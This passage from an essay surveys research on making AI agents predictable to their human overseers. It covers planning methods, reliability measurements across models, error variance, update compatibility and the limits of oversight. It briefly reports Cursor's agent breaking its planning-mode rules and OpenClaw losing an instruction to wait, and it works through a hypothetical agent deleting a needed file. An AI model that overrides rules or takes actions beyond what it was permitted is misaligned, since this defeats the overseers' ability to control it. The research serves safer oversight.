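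In the clean-up task, suppose that deleting the old configuration file has a cost of 3 units and asking first has a cost of 5. The developer expects the coding agent to ask, so deleting without asking counts as a difference of 1. Deleting then scores 3 + α and asking scores 5. The agent chooses the lower score, so it asks only if α is above 2.

The agent has no direct access to the plan the person expects. Zhang and colleagues approximated it by having people label each of a robot's actions with the task it seemed to serve. A program learned to imitate the labels, and the planner then avoided actions that would probably get no label. In simulations of a rover, the resulting plans were about 6.5% longer on average, based on the paper's table (the figure in its text is about 10%).

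They also showed 13 people videos of a robot arm stacking blocks. Some blocks were heavier than others, and the robot's planner had this information but the viewers could not see it. Viewers found a purpose for 78% of the actions in the most efficient plans and 97% in the plans designed to make sense to them. But seeing the purpose of an action is easier than predicting it, so this doesn't show that viewers could have predicted the robot's next action.

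### Three ways to cross a room

A robot's route can be explicable (close to what the observer expects), legible (revealing its goal) or predictable (revealing the rest of the route). *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the example of a robot with an arm sticking out that might take a detour to keep the arm away from a wall. The detour is not explicable to an observer who doesn't know about the arm.

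How predictable a plan is depends on when the observer makes the prediction. Chakraborti and colleagues point out in their taxonomy of these terms that a plan that is predictable before the first move also has to be explicable, because the observer can rely only on their expectations. An odd first move that reveals the rest of the plan could help an overseer who is following a run, but not one who has to set permissions before it starts.

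### First moves that give away the rest

*Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a planning method. A plan's *t-predictability* is the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first *t* actions will correctly guess all the rest. The planner chooses the plan with the highest t-predictability.

To calculate it, the planner needs a model of the observer. Fisac and colleagues assumed that people expect cheap routes more than expensive ones, but not with complete confidence:

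$$P(\text{rest of plan}) = \frac{e^{-\beta c(\text{rest of plan})}}{\sum_r e^{-\beta c(r)}}$$

The cost of a remaining route is *c*, and the sum covers every route *r* that would still reach the goal. The number β sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to save effort. Fisac and colleagues set it to 1.

Suppose an agent can start with action A or action B, which cost the same. After A, two remaining routes cost 4 each, so the observer can only guess and is right half the time. After B, the remaining routes cost 5 and 8, and the observer expects the cheaper one with probability

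$$\frac{e^{-5}}{e^{-5}+e^{-8}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3}} \approx 0.95$$

Starting with B takes the agent one extra unit of effort and raises the observer's chance of a correct guess from 50% to 95%. If the observer is less sure that the agent will save effort (β = 0.5), the chance after B is only 82%.

The method does not limit this extra cost. Its formula includes only the cost of the remaining route, so the planner would choose B even if B itself cost 20 units more than A. Adding the agent's total cost to the objective, as Zhang and colleagues did, would prevent this.

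Fisac and colleagues tested the method online with 200 people. Three simulated robots each had to visit five or six targets. One took the shortest route. Another planned for observers who had seen it visit one target, and the third for observers who had seen it visit two. Each participant saw a robot visit zero, one or two targets and then predicted the order of the rest.

The formula's predictions correlated with people's success rates at 0.87 across layouts and conditions. People who had seen no targets visited did best with the shortest-route robot, and people who had seen one did best with the robot designed to be predictable after one target. After two targets, people did better with both specially designed robots than with the shortest-route robot, but the difference between the two was not significant.

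The researchers chose layouts in which the three robots behaved differently and the expected gain was large, so the benefit on an ordinary layout would probably be smaller. They also did not report how much longer the predictable routes were.

Some participants disliked the odd first moves. One, who had seen fewer than two targets visited, wrote of the robot designed for two, "I want to beat this robot against a wall." Even participants who had seen two visited often found its first moves confusing. Fisac and colleagues suggest planning for several values of *t* at once.

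In a later experiment, 14 people worked alongside a real robot. Each person steered a small toy robot to jam sensors at the last three of five places before the larger robot reached them, so they had to predict its route. People succeeded significantly more often when the larger robot planned its route for an observer who had seen one move, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with it. This is some of the better evidence that a robot's route can help people act on their predictions, though the sample was small.

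### Planning around the observer's next guess

An overseer often needs to predict only the next action. In *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors*, Lepers, Thomas and colleagues (2024) had the agent plan by modelling what an observer expects it to do at each step. The agent assumes that the observer works out the best moves from the agent's current position and guesses one of them at random. It then chooses a route that minimises the expected number of wrong guesses.

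In an open room, going up and going right may be equally good, so the observer will be wrong half the time. Along a wall or in a corridor, there may be only one good move. The agent therefore heads for a wall and follows it, and sometimes takes a longer corridor to avoid a room.

Twenty people predicted every move of three agents in seven mazes, and the researchers analysed the results of 19. The first agent chose at random among the shortest routes. The second also took a shortest route but had a fixed order of preference among the four directions, which amounts to a habit. The third took the observer's guesses into account when planning.

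| Maze | Steps on the shortest route | Extra steps taken by the observer-aware agent | Wrong guesses: random choice | Wrong guesses: fixed habit | Wrong guesses: observer-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 13 | 0 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 0 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 15 | 0 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 0 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 84 | 2 | 12.8 | 10.1 | 2.3 |
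| 7 | 29 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The observer-aware agent took only four more steps than the others over all seven mazes, an increase of about 2%. In the sixth maze, two extra steps cut the number of wrong guesses to 2.3, compared with 10.1 even for the agent that had a habit.

But Lepers and colleagues designed that maze so that knowing the agent's habit would help little. In the other six mazes combined, people made slightly fewer mistakes with the habit (7.1) than with the observer-aware agent (8.0). The habit added no steps, and people learned it quickly, although the preferred directions could change from one maze to the next. Planning with an observer in mind seems most useful in complicated surroundings, where a habit is hard to spot.

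People also made mistakes that the observer model did not include. They were more likely to guess wrong when the observer-aware agent changed direction, and one wrong guess often led to another because they had already planned several key presses ahead.

### Training an agent to be less random

The planners described so far had a map and a list of possible moves. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards, may have neither. Ordinary training doesn't reward it for being predictable, and many methods encourage random actions so that it explores more.

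Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, added a penalty for randomness:

$$\text{reward} - k \times \text{entropy rate}$$

The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about what comes next, given what has happened so far. If two next states are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. If their probabilities are 90% and 10%, it is about 0.47 bits, and if the next state is certain, it is zero. The number *k* sets how heavily randomness is penalised. During training, the agent also learns a model that forecasts its next state, and the model's errors determine the penalty.

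In tests on a simulated highway, the agent earned reward for driving fast and lost it for collisions. With *k* at 1, it drove about 10% more slowly than an agent trained with the same standard algorithm but without the penalty, and it stopped overtaking. Its reward per step fell by about 9%, from 0.77 to 0.71. With *k* at 0.1, reward per step fell by about 5%. But total reward per drive rose from 18.9 to about 21, because the drives lasted longer. Whether the penalty hurt performance therefore depends on whether the designer measures reward per step or per drive.

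On a simulated roundabout, agents trained in this way kept a constant high speed to get through quickly. In simulated walking tasks, their movements varied less. Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe the rewards as near-optimal, depending on *k*.

No people tried to predict these agents' behaviour, and low entropy does not guarantee that they would have succeeded. Minimising entropy reduces aleatory uncertainty (randomness in the behaviour) but may not reduce the observer's epistemic uncertainty (not knowing the rule behind it), as with the program that deletes files according to character codes.

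The method also has a limitation that would matter for coding agents. To make training practical, the researchers replaced the true entropy rate with a measure of how uncertain each action's result is. This measure ignores randomness in the agent's choice of actions. In a software project where the result of every edit is fully determined, the penalty, if computed exactly, would be zero even for an agent that chose its edits at random.

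### When predictability pays for itself

An agent that surprises others may also slow itself down, because the others react to what they expected it to do. In *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, Chiva Gil, Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave simulated vehicles a program that forecasts traffic. Each vehicle also used the program to forecast its own movements, and was penalised for plans that departed from that forecast.

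Without the penalty, vehicles got stuck waiting for each other in 30% of runs at a junction and 73% of runs where two lanes merged. With the penalty, they never got stuck, and they travelled over 50% further. The forecasts had in effect given them a convention for who should go first.

The benefit was less clear-cut when the vehicle drove among recorded human drivers. At one crossing, a moderate penalty cut collisions from 43% of runs to none, while the vehicle covered 8% less distance. A larger penalty also prevented collisions but reduced the distance by 25%. At another crossing, the moderate penalty eliminated collisions, but some occurred again with the larger one. The recorded drivers could not react to the vehicle, and no one was asked to predict its behaviour, so these results are more about coordination than about how well people can predict the vehicle.

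An agent that gives predictability too much weight can fail at its task. In another of these simulations, an observer was 70% sure that a robot was heading for the wrong goal. When the robot was heavily penalised for surprising the observer, it never reached the right goal. Lepers and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which each attempt to reach the goal succeeds only 10% of the time. The observer's best guess is always that the agent will stay where it is, so an agent penalised only for the observer's wrong guesses about its next position does best by never trying. Sreedharan and colleagues similarly describe a robot in a cage, whose behaviour is easy to understand because it cannot do anything.

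### Who pays for an unexpected route?

An agent can keep its route and change what the person expects instead. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, studied this with a robot searching a damaged building. Its human commander has an old map that does not show which passages have collapsed or opened up. The robot can clear rubble to follow a route close to the one the commander expects, or take a more efficient route and tell the commander which changes to the building make that route the best one.

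Their planner minimises the number of changes to report plus α times the extra cost of the route. It can also take a somewhat longer route that needs a shorter explanation.

| Robot's plan | Average cost of the route | Average number of map changes to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest route | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Route the person expects | 16 | None |

On these averages, the expected route is best if α is below about 0.13, the compromise is best between 0.13 and 0.5, and the lowest-cost route is best above 0.5. These thresholds are only illustrative because the averages come from different sets of maps. Avoiding all explanations nearly tripled the cost of the route.

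The experiment had 27 participants, who judged whether each route was the best available and could ask for an explanation. The compromise gave them less to read, but they asked for an explanation about as often as they did with the cheapest route. They asked less often about the expected route, but still about a third of the time.

The scoring may have encouraged this caution. Participants lost 5 points for each explanation, but would supposedly have lost 400 for accepting an impossible route. The expected route also came up only 40 times, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. Still, people may want to check an agent's behaviour even when it has given up a lot to do what they expect.

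The planner counted the length of the explanation but not the effort of reading it. For a busy commander, reading about three map changes could be more of a burden than having the robot drive further. Some participants requested explanations far more often than others, which suggests the right balance differs between people.

These explanations were also reliable in a way that a language model's are not, because the planner had both maps and computed which differences made its route the best one. A coding agent could come closer to this reliability by reporting facts that the developer can check, such as "no file in this project refers to this one", instead of describing its reasons.

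A designer can also make a robot easier to predict by changing its surroundings. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a restaurant robot that cannot fit between two tables, although customers expect it to go that way. Two barriers would make the robot's actual route the obvious one. The restaurant only has to install the barriers once, whereas a robot that meets people's expectations by taking a longer route must do so on every trip. If a change costs 50 units and avoiding the detour saves two units per trip, the change breaks even after 25 trips. But barriers that help with one task may get in the way of another.

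### What carries over to language-model agents?

Measurements of how design changes affect people's predictions of language-model agents are very hard to find. The maze experiment would be easy to adapt to these agents. For example, a researcher could pause two versions of a coding agent at the same points, ask developers to predict the next action, and report the differences in wrong guesses and in steps, time or computation.

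The planning formulas are harder to transfer. To calculate t-predictability exactly, a planner has to list every way of finishing the task. Fisac and colleagues found that counting only the shortest remaining routes led to the same choice in 242 of 270 layouts when the observer had seen one move. But nobody can reliably list even the most efficient ways of finishing a large software task. A developer could have a second language model guess the agent's next action from its log, and penalise the agent when the guess is wrong. This would make the agent easier for that model to predict, but researchers would still have to test whether it helped people predict the agent.

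A developer can make an agent easier to predict by giving it narrower tools, which limit what it can do. In the clean-up task, the developer could replace the agent's delete command with one that moves files to an archive folder. They would no longer have to predict whether the agent will delete the configuration file, as long as it has no other way to do so. The nightly script could still fail if the agent moved the file, but the developer could put it back. However, someone has to empty the archive, and an agent with few tools may be unable to finish some tasks. Nobody seems to have measured how much better people predict an agent with fewer tools.

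The mazes provide some human evidence for fixed procedures, though from a much simpler agent. When several orders of work are equally good, an agent loses nothing by always using the same one. A coding agent could always run the tests first, then list the files it considers unused, and only then change anything. The developer could also see from the list what is likely to come next, as with action B in the worked example. Reducing the randomness in the model's choice of words would not be enough, because that can make repeated runs of one task more alike without giving the agent a habit that people can recognise in other projects.

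Written rules, such as "never delete a file that you did not create", can help the developer predict the agent's behaviour before the run starts. A rule is most likely to help if it meets the three conditions that Popowski and colleagues tested with ranking algorithms, but the agent also has to follow it. Cursor's agent broke the rules of its planning mode, and OpenClaw apparently lost Summer Yue's instruction to wait. Software that blocks the action is more reliable than a written rule, which the model may ignore or lose. A strict rule also prevents some useful work, such as deleting a file that really is unused.

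An agent can also ask before taking rare actions. The developer then only has to predict that it will ask, and can decide whether to allow the action when it does. Students who tried OpenClaw wanted it to ask before sending an email more than before any other action, but the study did not test how well they could predict its behaviour.

The time a developer spends answering questions depends on how many actions require one. Suppose a clean-up involves 100 edits and three deletions, and each question takes the developer 20 seconds. Asking about everything would take about 34 minutes, while asking only about deletions would take one minute. But the agent could destroy the configuration file by overwriting it with an empty one. If the software checks only for the delete command, it will treat this as an ordinary edit and the developer won't see a question.

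## Are more capable agents harder to predict?

Narrow tools and fixed habits can make an agent easier to predict, but developers mostly want the next model to be more capable. According to an old argument, greater capability must make an agent harder to predict. Anyone who could always predict a better chess player's next move could play just as well by making that move, so a weaker player cannot always predict it.

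### What the argument from superior skill proves

*Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. To write a program that played better than they did, its programmers had to give up the ability to predict its exact moves. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. Another Arbital article, *Vingean uncertainty*, reports that an editor rejected it and told Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

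The argument holds only if people can't learn perfect play and the predictor works without a machine's help. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, a person can learn the best moves and so predict them. A developer who first lets a copy of the agent clean up a disposable project, to see what it does, is using a machine's help.

Even then, the argument only rules out predicting every move exactly. A player might foresee 36 of a champion's 40 moves and lose because of the other four. The argument also relies on a peculiarity of chess, which is that anyone who can name a move can make it. A developer may correctly predict that a coding agent will rewrite a slow function, even if the developer couldn't write the faster version. Permissions usually cover kinds of action, such as deleting files or using the network, and predicting which kinds an agent will take requires much less skill than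 doing the work.

Outcomes can even become easier to predict as skill increases. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive, because he knows where the friend wants to go and trusts the friend's driving. This confidence applies only to the outcome the driver is aiming for. Similarly, a more skilful coding agent is more likely to finish the clean-up with all the tests passing, but the developer still doesn't know what will happen to the configuration file, because the nightly script isn't part of that goal.

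Overseers can also foresee limits on what an agent will do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice cannot imagine every move a chess program might make, but knows that the program won't knock over the board. Likewise, someone who knows that an agent refuses requests for malware can predict a refusal without knowing how to write malware. Overseers can be less sure of the limits when an agent has wide access to a computer, because it may be able to reach a result in ways they have not thought of.

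Unpredictability also doesn't show that an agent is skilful. *Vingean uncertainty* describes an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position, a person estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. The person finds both players equally hard to predict, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move by Deep Blue probably means it found something the person missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. An overseer who sees an agent do something unexpected has to work out which has happened. For example, a coding agent that deletes the configuration file may have found good evidence that nobody needs it, or it may have guessed.

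### Fifteen models, five runs per task

The argument from skill concerns the gap between a person and an agent. Whether newer models behave more erratically than older ones is a separate question, which Rabanser and colleagues tested on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which models change bookings and issue refunds for simulated airline customers. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data.

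Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, although both were clearly more accurate. The tests do not cover Claude Opus 4.8 or any later model.

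The rise is small partly because a third of the score had little room to improve. The score averages the agent's consistency, its robustness to changes and the quality of its own confidence estimates, and robustness was already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every model, including the weakest.

Consistency matters more to an overseer, and it has no simple relationship with accuracy. These are five of the 15 agents on the tracker:

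| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Consistency in the order of actions | Telling its successes from its failures (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 79.0% | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 27.6% | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The agent that failed most often was almost as consistent as the best ones, because an agent that nearly always fails gets nearly the same result every time. After correcting for having only five runs, the formula linking outcome consistency to the best achievable Brier score gives about 0.05 for the most accurate agent, 0.06 for the least accurate, and 0.14 for the agent that succeeded half the time. On these tasks, a moderately capable agent was the hardest to predict, even for someone who knew its true chance of success on every task.

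The order of an agent's actions varied from run to run about as much for the strongest agents as for the weakest. Agents tended to use similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, so an overseer may be able to forecast what an agent will do but not when. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more between runs.

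The researchers use "predictability" to mean the quality of the confidence an agent reports after finishing each task. Recent models were better calibrated, but a user cannot tell from calibration alone which tasks an agent got wrong. The ability to separate successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse at it than earlier ones.

The researchers didn't ask people to predict what these agents would do, so the consistency results only put an upper limit on how well a person could predict them. They also ran the agents with only one type of agent software on each benchmark, and acknowledge that other software might give different results.

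They accept the objection that a capable enough agent would be reliable anyway, but only for an agent that never fails, and current agents are far from that. Two agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks can still differ greatly in how predictable they are, because one may always fail on the same fifth of the tasks while the other fails on a different fifth each time. A user can learn not to give the first agent the tasks it fails.

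### How much of an agent's error is random?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether more capable models fail in a systematic way or at random. They split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the desired behaviour. Variance is how much individual runs differ from that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

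Suppose a coding agent should always ask before deleting a file. Each run scores 1 if the agent asks and 0 if it does not, and error is the average squared distance from 1. An agent that asks in 80% of runs has an average score of 0.8. Its squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so variance accounts for 80% of its total error of 0.20.

| How often the agent asks | Total error | Squared bias | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
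|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 20% of runs | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 80% of runs | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 99% of runs | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

In this example, the variance equals the best achievable Brier score. The agents that ask in 20% and 80% of runs are therefore equally hard to predict, although the second has four times the incoherence. The last agent has the highest incoherence in the table, but an overseer who always expects it to ask will be wrong only once in 100 runs. For a single behaviour, incoherence equals the rate of correct behaviour, so it rises whenever the agent improves. Over many tasks the relationship is looser, because an agent that always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others has no variance.

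The blog post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes a related objection. Incoherence can be close to 100% when the total error is tiny, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. The measure may still help answer the paper's question about what kind of failure to expect, but an overseer who wants to predict an agent needs to know the variance itself.

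The results indicate fairly clearly that models' errors are less predictable on harder tasks. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, safety questions and coding problems, usually running each at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that was due to variance.

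Questions that need longer reasoning are usually harder too, so this pattern alone does not show that length matters. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiment leaves the paper's conclusion underdetermined. The researchers partly addressed this problem by comparing repeated runs of the same question or coding task. Runs longer than the median were noticeably more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. It could still be that a run becomes long because something has gone wrong. Either way, an unusually long run gives an overseer a reason to pay more attention.

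The results for larger models are mixed. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on general-knowledge questions. Larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions, and their errors on easy questions were also less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the researchers describe this trend as noisy.

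The increase was clearer in a toy task, where small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias and variance both fell, but bias fell much faster, so variance made up a larger share of the error. The larger networks' end results still varied less from one run to the next.

Developers can reduce variance by averaging several attempts. With o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts, so averaging ten answers cut it to about a tenth. This works for answers to questions, but not for actions such as deleting a file, which an agent can't repeat and average.

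Hägele and colleagues did this work in the summer of 2025, and developers have since released several generations of models. Later tests by Rabanser and colleagues suggest that variation between runs persists, though those tests do not split errors in the same way.

### Updates that move the errors

A person who has learned to predict one version of a system may mispredict the next, even if it is better. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an online game. Workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if right and cost 16 cents if wrong, or have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing.

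The researchers assigned the correct answers at random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves. They could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a rule, such as being wrong about all blue squares. Someone who always accepted its answers would break even on average.

After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers updated Marvin to be right 85% of the time. For some workers, the new mistakes were a subset of the old ones. For example, Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares. This kind of update raised the team's score. For other workers, Marvin also started making mistakes on objects it used to get right, and these teams scored lower than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin.

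The loss can be large. Suppose a worker knows exactly when the old Marvin is wrong. Out of 100 objects, they accept the 80 correct answers and earn $3.20. After the update, Marvin makes 15 mistakes, all on objects where the worker trusts it. If the worker carries on as before, they ignore Marvin on the 20 objects where it is now right and accept its answers on the other 80. They earn 4 cents for each of the 65 correct answers they accept and lose 16 cents for each of the 15 wrong ones, for a total of 20 cents. A worker with no mental model, who accepts every answer, would now earn $1.00.

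Scores stabilised again later in the game as workers learned the new pattern. The harm done by an update therefore depends on how quickly people notice the change and relearn, and on how long they have before the next update. The workers found out after every round whether they had been right, but a developer may not find out for weeks that a new version of an agent has started deleting files that the old one left alone.

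Bansal and colleagues also measured a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the updated model also gets right. They trained simple models to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The updated models were better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%.

To improve this, they added a penalty to the training objective. If *L* is the usual penalty for the new model's error on an example, the new objective is

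$$L_c = L + \lambda D, \qquad D = \begin{cases} L & \text{if the old model was right} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The number λ sets how much compatibility matters. When λ is 2, an error counts three times as much on an example the old model got right as on one it got wrong. Bansal and colleagues found that they could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but that very high compatibility could make the model noticeably less accurate.

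This penalty preserves only the old model's correct answers. An overseer may also have learned to expect particular mistakes, and will mispredict the new model when it stops making them. Bansal and colleagues also tried a version that rewards the new model for matching the old one, whether the old one was right or wrong. That should preserve more of what an overseer has learned, but it also preserves the old model's mistakes.

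The experiment is some of the best evidence that a better system can make people's predictions worse, because the researchers changed the system and measured the effect on people. But the participants were predicting whether Marvin's advice was right, and its mistakes followed a simple rule. An agent takes many kinds of action, and an update may change only some of them. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend documenting every change to a model, its instructions or its tools and retesting whatever the change could affect, since evidence about the old version may no longer hold. An overseer's experience with the old version may be out of date for the same reason.

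### What past behaviour leaves open

Even when the agent stays the same, its overseer may have to predict it in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out mathematically how much an observer could infer from watching an agent in one environment. Their main results rest on some generous assumptions:

- The agent behaves as if it has a world model, an internal picture of what causes what.
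- In the environment where the observer watched it, this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions.
- The agent always chooses the action that it expects to have the best result.
- The observer can measure what the agent counts as a good result.

The main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients come in five equally common types, which the observer cannot tell apart, and two of these types have good blood pressure. The observer knows how often each treatment helps patients with good and poor blood pressure. The AI then must treat patients who are also taking a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure.

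| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Treatment that usually helps | With the second drug, according to model 1 | With the second drug, according to model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | B | B | B |
| 2 | Poor | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Poor | A | B | A |
| 4 | Good | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | B | A |

Both models fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer cannot tell which one the AI has, and more observation of the same kind would not help. In ordinary conditions, treatment B helps three types of patient and A helps two, so the AI prefers B. With the second drug, an AI using model 1 expects B to help four types and A only one, so it keeps choosing B. An AI using model 2 expects A to help four types and B only two, so it switches to A.

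The observations still narrow the possibilities. In this example, the smallest advantage that the AI could believe B has over A is

$$P_B(\text{good blood pressure, helped}) + P_A(\text{good blood pressure, not helped}) - 1$$

where the subscript shows which treatment the patient received. Here that is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The largest possible advantage is 0.8, so the AI could prefer either treatment. If the smallest advantage were above zero, the observer could be certain that the AI would not choose A.

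Even if B helped every patient with good blood pressure and A helped none of them, the observer could rule out A only if more than half of the observed patients already had good blood pressure. An overseer can therefore learn most about how an agent will behave in new conditions by watching it when similar conditions occur. Observing the agent in several environments also helps, because it rules out more of the possible world models. But if the agent learns that something has changed without learning what, the observer cannot rule out any action.

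Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. The range of possible preferences widens if the agent's beliefs are only roughly accurate, or if it pursues a goal only correlated with the result the observer measures. If the observer knows nothing about how the goal and the measured result are related, they can infer nothing from past behaviour about what the agent will prefer.

None of this implies that more capable agents are harder to predict. If anything, the assumptions fit capable agents better, since a competent agent is more likely to understand the effects of its actions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) supports the first assumption by proving that an agent able to handle a wide enough range of tasks must have a world model encoded in its behaviour. The proof covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, and it does not show that the agent uses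 the model to plan. The assumption that an agent always chooses what it expects to be best is also doubtful for language-model agents, which can act differently when they repeat the same task.

### Is there a trade-off?

Designers sometimes have to give up performance to make an agent predictable, but in the maze experiment a fixed habit made an agent easier to predict without reducing its performance. Even where there is a trade-off, it does not imply that more capable agents are less predictable. For example, a robot loses time if it takes a detour to match what its observer expects, but making the robot faster would not necessarily make it harder to predict.

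There is little evidence comparing models, because no published study seems to have asked the same people to predict agents of clearly different capability. Popowski and colleagues' tests of ranking algorithms suggest that complexity alone does not prevent prediction. Vafa and colleagues found only a very small disadvantage for larger models when mistakes have serious consequences. Measured consistency does not generally decline as models improve, and the most accurate agents on the Princeton tracker are among the most consistent in their results.

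The case for a trade-off between capability and predictability is strongest when an agent is updated. Even then, greater capability is not directly the cause of the harm, since an update that only removed mistakes helped the team. The harm came from new mistakes in cases where people had learned to trust the agent, and an update that made the agent less accurate could also introduce such mistakes.

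Overseers may still find that their agents become harder to predict over time, because people give more capable agents harder work. Suppose a developer used to have an old agent rename variables and now has a new one restructure whole projects. The new agent may be more predictable than the old one at renaming variables, as the results for easy questions suggest, but its runs are much longer and include decisions that the developer has never watched it make. To separate these effects, researchers could have the same developers predict what an old and a new agent will do on identical tasks, and then on the tasks that people normally give to each.

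## Does predicting an agent better lead to better oversight?

An accurate prediction prevents harm only if the overseer can use it. To save the configuration file in the clean-up task, the developer has to foresee that the coding agent may delete it, look at the run while the agent is choosing files to delete, recognise that the file is still in use, and stop the agent in time.

Better prediction helps an overseer prevent harm, but the other three steps limit how much. Suppose an overseer succeeds at each of the four steps 80% of the time, given success at the steps before it. They will prevent 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the harm. If they foresaw every problem but were no better at the other steps, they would prevent about 51%.

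A Social Science Research Council primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory lists similar requirements for oversight. Users have to know the system's capabilities and limitations, see enough of what it does, have real control over it, and intervene before small problems grow.

The developer can sometimes skip most of these steps. If they predict before the run that the agent will delete the file, they can make it read-only or back it up, and then they don't have to notice the deletion as it happens. Prediction could therefore improve oversight even if people are bad at spotting errors.

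### Choosing what to review

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, five of them harmful, and the overseer has time to review ten.

| What the overseer does | Accuracy of the predictions | Harmful actions among those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts that every action is fine and reviews none | 95% | 0 |
| Reviews ten actions at random | No predictions | 0.5 on average |
| Ranks the actions by risk and reviews the top ten, three of which are harmful | 91% | 3 |

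The 91% accuracy figure counts the overseer's top ten actions as predictions of harm, which gives seven false alarms and two missed harmful actions. Always predicting "fine" would be more accurate, but the overseer's predictions are far more useful because reviewing the top ten finds three of the five harmful actions. Reviewing ten actions at random has a 58% chance of finding none.

The ranking lets the overseer catch at most three harmful actions, but they may catch fewer because they can review a harmful action and see nothing wrong with it. If they recognise half of the three, they will catch 1.5 on average.

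*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that sending too many actions to a tired reviewer can reduce safety. Suppose an overseer recognises 60% of harmful actions when reviewing the ranked ten but only 20% when reviewing all 100. They would catch an average of 1.8 harmful actions in the first case and 1.0 in the second.

A bad ranking of actions can be worse than no ranking. If none of the top ten actions is harmful, the overseer would have done better to pick ten at random. People often don't notice how badly they are predicting a system.

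### Finding errors in finished work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how 36 people with basic or better Python skills oversaw a coding agent. Each participant completed six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In two others, it had a fault that made an automatic test fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the test did not catch. Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions.

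Participants completed three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then completed another three. They fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39%).

| What participants did in tasks with a silent defect | Before feedback (36 tasks) | After feedback (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 33 | 32 |
| Made a check aimed at the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
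| Obtained evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
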